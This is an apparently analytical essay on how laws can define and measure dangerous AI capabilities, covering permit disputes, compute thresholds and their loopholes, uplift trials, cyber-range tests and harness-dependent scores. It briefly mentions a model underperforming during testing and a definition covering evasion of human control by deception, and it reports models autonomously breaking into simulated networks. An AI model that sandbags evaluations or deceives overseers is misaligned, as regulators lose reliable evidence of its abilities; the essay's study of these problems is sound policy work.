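On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in Volvos that steered and braked by themselves, with an employee behind the wheel. Uber had not applied for a permit, and the department told it to stop the same day. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, replied that the law did not apply because the cars could not drive without a person monitoring them. He argued that they therefore lacked the capability in the definition and were no different from a Tesla on Autopilot, which needed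 no permit.

The department's reading of the definition was better than Uber's, although Uber had a respectable case on the definition's wording alone. The same section of the code requires the driver of a test car to sit in the driver's seat "monitoring the safe operation" of the vehicle. Test cars need monitoring until they are finished, so if a car that needs monitoring is not autonomous, the testing rules apply to almost nothing. About 20 other companies had already taken out permits.

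No court ruled on the point. On 21 December the department revoked the registrations of 16 of the cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. The company returned with a permit in March 2017. The department's later regulations, in force since April 2018, address the argument by defining a test vehicle as one whose technology does the driving but needs a human to supervise it continuously.

The ability test still gave odd results. Tesla later sold software that steered through city streets under the owner's supervision. The department at first accepted Tesla's description of it as driver assistance, then told the company in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. A driverless shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace clearly has the capability but endangers hardly anyone.

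An AI developer could argue, much as Uber did, that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack because a skilled person has to guide it. A statute that uses the word "capability" therefore needs to state how much human help and which tools the tester may provide.

### Named functions

A list avoids some of this trouble by naming what it covers. The EU AI Act, for example, prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The ban therefore seems to cover a tutoring program that detects frustration in a pupil's face and offers an easier exercise. It would not cover software that ranks employees by the mood of their emails, because the wording of an email is not biometric data.

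Lists for biology have the same problem. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that Congress should control specific capabilities instead of AI systems in general. He would focus on abilities that used to be impossible or available only to a few well-resourced groups, and leave "boring AI" such as scheduling software to existing law. He says broad rules burden small firms most because large ones can afford compliance departments. One of his proposals would require close supervision of any system "capable of protein folding prediction or genetic sequence optimization".

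Biologists routinely use AlphaFold to predict how a protein folds, which means working out its three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and much of this work is drug research. Frazier's wording would put all of these biologists under supervision, but it would leave out a chatbot that cannot predict protein structures yet can answer a novice's questions about laboratory technique. The general argument for narrow rules may still hold, but it depends on someone writing the rules well. Frazier concedes that his test has unclear edges. For example, he says people can reasonably disagree about whether AI's ability to infer private facts is a new threat or an old one made worse.

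### Test scores

A law can define a dangerous capability by a test score instead of a verbal description. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, June 2026) uses a classified hacking benchmark to decide which models it covers. Such tests may or may not be reliable, but even a perfectly reliable hacking test would give the same score to a model that helps criminals break into systems and an equally capable one that helps security professionals protect them.

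The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", and to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities. A model with a high score is therefore both something to examine before release and something defenders ought to have. A score can also miss a danger, because a weaker model may fall below the threshold in the government's test and exceed it a month later, once a skilled team has connected it to better tools.

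*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives another reason why choosing the threshold is hard. One more point on an AI benchmark does not always mean the same improvement, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. A regulator can sort models into two groups just by ranking them, but deciding where the line belongs requires knowing what harm becomes possible at 80 points that was not possible at 70, and the score does not show this.

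Some definitions avoid an absolute level by comparing models with one another. The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Such a definition does not need amending as models improve. But a model can drop out of the rules when a competitor releases a better one, even though it is no less dangerous than before. If progress slows, last year's best performance is close to this year's, and Brundage and colleagues point out that very few systems would then qualify. They also acknowledge that a model trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. Conversely,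 a relative test covers a model that leads in translation and essay-writing but is mediocre at biology.

### Uplift to a person of stated skill

Uplift definitions measure what people achieve with the model. If *p*₀ is the share of people who complete a harmful task with the tools they already had, and *p*₁ is the share who complete it with the model as well, then

uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Suppose 2 novices in 100 succeed without the model and 6 in 100 succeed with it. This uplift sounds larger when described as a tripling than as an increase of 4 percentage points, so a rule has to specify whether it measures uplift as a ratio or a difference.

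The leading AI companies define their biology thresholds this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices with a basic relevant background to create known biological or chemical threats. The lower of the two thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds" in making or obtaining such weapons and using them. Both companies have a higher threshold for novel threats.

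A novice threshold misses a model that is useless to beginners but saves a trained virologist a year's work, which is one reason to add a higher threshold as well. The novice threshold may also cover a model that is an excellent laboratory tutor, because many of the skills that help a student with ordinary experiments would also help with dangerous ones.

A less obvious choice is the baseline, *p*₀. OpenAI's framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were everything available today, including last year's models, each release might add only a point or two. Ten releases could then raise a novice's chances by 15 points without any of them crossing a 5-point threshold. A fixed baseline prevents this, but a new model may then cross the threshold by giving help that people can already get from an older open-weight model, in which case restricting the new one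 achieves little.

For hacking, OpenAI's "High" threshold depends more on automation than on the user's skill. A model reaches this threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach the "Critical" threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed cyber operations as an area to investigate but set no formal threshold for them.

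### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All the company thresholds above concern what a model can do or help people do. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, distinguishes these capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

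The difference shows up when a developer changes who can use a model. Suppose 1,000 criminals would try a certain fraud with it, the model raises their success rate by 4 points, and each success costs victims $1 million. The expected extra damage is

1,000 × 0.04 × $1 million = $40 million.

If the developer restricts the model to vetted customers and only five criminals get past the vetting, the figure falls to $200,000. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold treats the two releases alike, while a risk threshold might allow the restricted release and forbid the open one.

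Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mostly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. That approach seems right for law as well, at least for now. In the fraud example, somebody had to invent the number of criminals, and a company whose release depended on that number would find reasons to make it small.

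### A definition that used nearly everything

President Biden's order of October 2023, which the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out in full, mixed most of these methods. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network;
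- applies across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so.

The definition gave three examples of such tasks. The first was an uplift test for weapons, met by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". The second was powerful offensive hacking through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws, and the third was evading human control by deception. A model qualified even if it had safeguards, so a developer could not escape the definition by adding a filter. Because the definition included models that could easily be modified to perform these tasks, it also covered models whose refusals a user could train away.

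The definition covered defensive tools. In the same order, Biden told the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to run pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government software, and a model good enough for that job could well qualify as dual-use. The definition excluded small models, because it set a minimum parameter count, and models that can only do biology, because it required a model to be applicable across a wide range of contexts.

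The definition's wording had little effect in practice. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold partly filled the gap in the definition. ESM3, a protein model that its developers used to design a new fluorescent protein, took about 10²⁴ operations to train and would have exceeded the biological threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known general-purpose model had passed 10²⁶ by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

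### Why laws count computation

A compute threshold is the crudest of these methods, and it has been the most popular with legislators. For a typical language model, the number of operations in training is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Meta's Llama 3.1, in its largest version, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the one in Biden's order.

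The justification for a compute threshold comes from scaling laws, which describe the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them. Operations are also easy to count, and a developer knows the approximate total before training starts because it has to reserve the machines. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. No capability test can give that much warning. Brundage and colleagues add that imperfect proxies are more predictable for the companies concerned. The threshold also spares small firms. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs around $100 million.

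The AI Act's threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A developer may try to rebut it, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. This is a sensible use of a proxy because officials can correct for models it wrongly covers or misses without new legislation, although each correction takes work.

The EU's compute threshold misclassifies some models, and these mistakes need correcting. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is now far behind the most advanced models but still exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, performed close to the leading American models of the time but falls below it. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,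 a third of the EU figure.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this kind of objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. In his veto message, he asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The expert report he then commissioned was more favorable to proxies. In it, Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

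### Loopholes in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways a developer can get a more capable model without a matching rise in the computation that the law counts. The table gives their estimates from the start of 2025.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | Detectable general improvement from about 15% extra computation | Probably counts |
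| Model reuse | Trains a new model with help from an existing one | Up to about 10 times less training computation | Not addressed |
| Model expansion | Adds untrained parts to a trained model, then trains the larger model | 20–76% less training computation | Probably counts, but the total may stay below the threshold |
| Heavier use of the finished model | Spends 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each request | Equivalent to about 100 times more training | Does not appear to count |

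The fine-tuning figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2 per cent fall in error as the smallest that a tester could confidently detect. The computation must then grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15. They recommended that Biden's threshold should include fine-tuning only above that share. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with another 1.5 × 10²⁵ would then cross the 10²⁶ line.

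Some cut-off is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning often takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. But Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a training method that drastically improved performance on some tasks using between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the original computation. A regulator worried about one capability can't assume that light fine-tuning is harmless, because a small amount of training may be enough to improve a single skill.

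Model reuse creates a larger gap. In distillation, the most common form, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher" model. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. The AI Act counts computation used to generate synthetic data, which arguably includes the computation used to write the teacher's answers, but not the far greater amount used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student of a teacher above the threshold, or dividing the threshold by ten for reused models. The first suggestion is better because the savings they cite range from 60 per cent in one set of distillation experiments to a factor of 50 in another, so any single correction would be wrong for most models.

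Computation used after training is probably the hardest loophole to close, because a count made at the end of training cannot include it. A developer or customer can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and keep the best answer. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more computation on each request can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training computation. They doubt that many developers would do this to avoid regulation, because it makes every request more expensive. That expense is more likely to deter a developer with millions of users than a hacker, who may need only one success and would pay a lot for it.

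### Perplexity as a limit

Both the loopholes and DeepSeek-V3 suggest measuring what training achieved instead of the resources it used. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits that would use perplexity as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea of limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each successive limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. These limits would apply to a model's overall ability, unlike the thresholds for biology or hacking.

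Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of those probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model did as well as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

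Perplexity has an advantage over computation as a trigger because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train and its model predicts text better for the same number of operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who for this reason considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" but is not sure it is exactly the right metric.

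Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, called the measure an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. It describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It misses much of what makes current models capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

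Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of how much progress perplexity misses. It compares open-weight reasoning models using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly because a cap would leave developers with only the later stages to work on. Kaplan expects this distortion, which would make the cap weaker than the estimate suggests.

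Perplexity is an even worse measure of any particular danger. Kaplan lists writing code among the skills reinforcement learning teaches, so two models with equal perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to hack. A biology model trained only on genetic sequences would predict ordinary prose very badly, so any perplexity limit would allow it. Perplexity may be useful for pacing AI development as a whole, which is what its supporters want, but regulators can't use it to identify which models can do a specific harmful thing.

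### Drafting a definition for hacking

Suppose a legislature wants to regulate the ability to find and exploit software flaws. As a test case, it considers a company that makes hospital-records software and runs a defensive AI tool on its own code every night. The tool looks for flaws, attacks an isolated copy of the program to prove each flaw is real, and writes a fix.

A first draft might cover any model that "can find and exploit flaws in software". The hospital company's tool falls within it, as do many ordinary coding assistants, since a flaw in a student's homework is still a flaw. The draft also leaves room for Uber's argument, because it does not mention human help. A better version would read:

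*A model has the covered capability if, when a skilled user equips it with commonly available tools but gives it no guidance after the start, it can find previously unknown flaws in widely used and well-maintained software and turn them into working attacks.*

This definition excludes the homework checker and a chatbot that explains flaws already in the news, but it includes a modest model that becomes very capable with good tools. It still includes the hospital company's tool if that tool works well, because the best way to show that a flaw matters is to exploit it.

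The legislature could delete "turn them into working attacks" and regulate discovery alone, but that would cover still more defensive software. If it regulated only the attacks, the law would not cover a model that precisely describes an unknown flaw and leaves the last step to a competent criminal. Adding "for criminal purposes" would bring back the German problem of excluding general-purpose models altogether. Adding "without the owner's permission" would make the definition depend on a fact about the user, since the model performs the same steps on the same code whether the person asking owns the program or stole it.

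Export controllers have already faced the problem of defining a dangerous capability. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added to its control list tools for producing and delivering "intrusion software", programs designed to evade a computer's defences. When the US government published draft rules in 2015, security researchers objected that the controls would cover their testing tools and their warnings to software makers about flaws. In 2017 the member countries agreed exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyberattacks. Exempting these activities solved much of the problem after the countries had failed to find a technical description that covered only attackers' tools.

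The same approach would work for the draft definition, which can stay broad while the duty distinguishes between users. Before offering a customer the capability, a supplier would have to check that the customer has the right to test the software, and it would have to keep records of use. The hospital company would easily pass this check. Volunteers who maintain open-source software would be harder to assess, because anyone may lawfully examine their code, including people planning to attack it. For an open-weight model, the duty would amount to a ban on release, since the developer cannot check who downloads a copy.

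## Can a capability be measured well enough to trigger legal duties?

A legislature that adopted the draft hacking definition would still need someone to determine which models meet it. This requires an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Success on the test is good evidence that the model has the ability, but failure, unlike a low exhaust reading, is weak evidence that it doesn't. A law that relies on test scores must account for this asymmetry.

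### How testers run an evaluation

An evaluator starts by choosing a task that represents the harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. For a range called The Last Ones, AISI imitated a company's network and divided the attack into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them all.

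A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers next connect it to a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this software sets which tools the model can reach and what it remembers between requests. The testers also set a budget, often a maximum number of tokens. Because the model may take a different route each time, they run the task repeatedly and score every attempt. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

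The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, and the result depends on the scoring method. Those ten attempts can be scored as a 30 per cent success rate, as 69 per cent average progress, or as a pass if one complete attack is enough. The security-testing firm Irregular uses the "at least once" method for one of its test sets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once. This method suits a law about misuse, since a criminal can often try again. But more attempts raise any model's score, so the law would have to fix the number of attempts.

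Results from a small number of attempts also depend heavily on luck. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version may well be better at hacking, but if the two versions were equally good, and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide 37 per cent of the time. A law with a threshold of 50 per cent would cover the later version and exempt the earlier one, possibly because of chance alone.

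*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to handle uncertainty in test results. A developer can check that its average result is below the threshold, or that the upper end of the confidence interval is. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends more testing with a larger sample. It also recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

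### Why a result is a lower bound

Testers see only what a model does with the prompts, tools and budget they gave it. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, unless the test is faulty, for example because the answers were in the training data. Other people can later get a higher score from the same model.

The token limit alone can decide whether a model passes a test. AISI also measures hacking ability by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate, which let models use up to 2.5 million tokens. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a harder AISI network in November, its median run used 73.1 million tokens. The earlier limit would have stopped that run about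 3 per cent of the way through, and the tester would have recorded a failure.

Better tools can have as large an effect. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running models, connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to its own harness and reported a score of 99.95 per cent on a set of puzzle games, up from 30.16 per cent. This required no new release from Anthropic, so a regulator relying on the earlier score would have had no reason to reassess the model.

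A model may also perform below its ability during testing, much as some diesel engines ran more cleanly in the laboratory than on the road.

The usual remedy is a margin of safety. Raman and colleagues suggest that for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw after release, a threshold might be set about halfway to the level of a human expert. It is hard to say whether that margin is enough, because estimates of how fast capabilities grow can change quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking time horizon of leading models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The horizon grows a little less than threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second, so a margin that seemed more than large enough in November would have seemed too small by February.

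### The arithmetic of rare success

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that a tester sees no success in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, ten attempts give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. More often than not, the tester will see ten failures. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs

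*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

which means 59 attempts.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 299 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 59 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 5 |

By the same formula, a tester who sees ten failures in ten attempts can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 26 per cent.

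How much a rare success matters depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is more than 99 per cent. Someone attacking a live company network risks setting off an alarm each time, so a 5 per cent success rate is less useful to them. A legislature could reasonably set a lower success-rate threshold for finding flaws in downloaded programs than for attacking live networks.

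A model that fails 59 times against one simulated network might still do better against another, so repeating the test can't fully establish what the model can do. Partial scores help more than repetition. If a model never finishes an attack but regularly completes 22 of 32 steps, it is close to succeeding, and a regulator can act before the first full success.

### Zero Energy, a simulated company

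AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no intentionally planted route, so it tests whether a model can discover one for itself.

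Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details. It had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems by recovering one protected password hash (a scrambled form of the password). The testers gave it no guidance beyond that goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

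Luck does not plausibly explain these results. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts show only that the true success rate is above 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but that is a high rate for breaking into a hardened network. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

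The test conditions still limit how far the results apply outside the laboratory. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of them. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

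Other conditions could have made the attack harder than usual. The fictional company had no real staff to trick and none of the neglected old systems found in most real networks. AISI also thinks that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Nobody can combine these effects to say whether a real company would be easier or harder to break into.

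The safeguards were also off, which was the right choice for measuring a capability. A rule about the product customers use would need a second test with the safeguards on.

If a law used Zero Energy as its trigger, a developer's lawyers would probably first argue that the models skipped the stage of the attack involving the router, so a statute that required a complete break-in from outside might not cover them. They would then point out that the test had no defenders. A court could accept both points and still find that the models can attack a hardened network without human help. It would have much more trouble estimating how often they would succeed against a company with a security team.

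Tests on real targets showed a smaller gap between the two models. Irregular had them look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore do some of the same work even though it never beat Zero Energy, and a pass-or-fail range had overstated the gap. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide, because both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. A threshold set at "hard" might be easier to cross than one set at "medium".

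DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry and its cyber-defence agency, also warns that tests in synthetic environments give "a limited understanding of real-world use". The government instead held weekly sessions in which specialists used advanced models to scan its own public code. A regulator could use the same approach for finding flaws, because the code's owner can give permission, but permission for a realistic attack on a working hospital would be much harder to get.

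### Novices in a biology laboratory

A test of the model alone can't measure uplift, because it leaves out the person using the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants were given five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

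Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

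AI users did better on the smaller tasks. On cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest a modest benefit of uncertain size.

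At the time, leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests. A legal trigger based on those scores could have covered the models in the trial, while one that required a proven increase in novices' success would have exempted them. Hong and colleagues suggest reasons for the gap between test scores and novices' results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, which may be why both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

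The trial also shows how hard uplift is to measure, though uplift seems the better trigger because it is closer to the harm. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The actual rates were so low that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks with AI. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

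A regulator who treated "no significant difference" between groups of people as proof of safety would therefore be repeating the mistake of treating ten failed runs as proof that a model lacks a capability. Such trials are also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while this one was running, so the researchers added them partway through, and the results weren't published until February 2026, six months after the last session. The researchers also warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case, because people are getting better at using AI and newer tools make fewer mistakes. A legislature could use an uplift trial to check whether its cheaper tests predict anything in a real laboratory, but it can't realistically require one for every release.

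### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. It tests general reasoning and has nothing to do with weapons, but it provides the clearest evidence of how much a score depends on the test setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November 2026, but only with a special setup. Zvi Mowshowitz that month quoted figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, showing that the model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. If the legal threshold had been 80 per cent, the regulator's choice of setup would have decided whether the law applied.

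ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two test setups in its account of the previous model. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected. On the adapted harness it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, and the best run was also cheaper.

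ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The adapted score is the relevant one for a rule about capability because it shows what the model can do when well equipped. The standard score is better for treating companies equally and for telling them in advance how a regulator will test their models. A law could use a standard harness for routine screening and let the regulator or an outside team try to get a higher score.

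Tying legal duties to test scores would also change companies' incentives. The Decoder reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent in July 2026 on the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI wanted a high score, and responded with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which argued that the test had understated what the model could do. If a high score had triggered a licence requirement, OpenAI would have had good reason to leave those two settings off.

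### Should a test result be decisive?

A law can attach duties automatically to a score, or it can use the score as a reason for officials to look more closely. One argument for automatic duties is that developers know in advance what the law requires and officials can't single out one company. The export controls of June 2026 offered neither assurance. Automatic duties are also harder to lobby away than a closer look, which can end with officials doing nothing. Raman and colleagues argue that thresholds should be "good, not perfect" because evidence is scarce and the worst harms are irreversible.

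Every number in a capability test depends on choices that a company can influence or dispute, and the tests leave out much of what makes a model dangerous or safe. Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous tests of a model in isolation can't establish whether a company's safety claims are true, because the risk also depends on the model's computing hardware and how the model is run. They add that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. If a model could be taken off the market because of a test score alone, mistakes would be harmful because defenders would lose the model too, as they did in June.

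The objections are persuasive against automatic bans, but much less so against automatic duties to do more testing, protect the model from theft or report to a regulator. Those duties do limited harm if the test was wrong, so a high score on a well-designed test should be enough to impose them. Withdrawal from the market should require more evidence, including how well the safeguards work and whether the model adds much to what people can already get without it.

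A low score shouldn't automatically exempt a model. If a rule applies only when a test demonstrates the capability, a developer benefits from running few attempts with poor tools. If the duties instead apply until the developer can rule the capability out, it benefits from testing thoroughly. After ten failures, the success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. A developer would need at least 59 attempts to show that the rate was below 5 per cent, and the regulator could insist on a good harness. OpenAI followed similar logic before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its preliminary tests had not established that the model reached the "Critical" level for hacking, but it could not rule that out, so it strengthened its safeguards and security controls.

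The drawback of this approach is that no finite number of failures proves that a model lacks a capability. The law has to specify how much doubt is acceptable, or no model could ever be cleared, and how long a clearance lasts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a capability test, the conditions would include the model version, the harness and the token budget. A clearance based on Opus 5's score of 30 per cent would then have lapsed when an outside team's harness raised the score to 99.95 per cent.

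## Can one dangerous capability be removed or restricted without harming the rest of the model?

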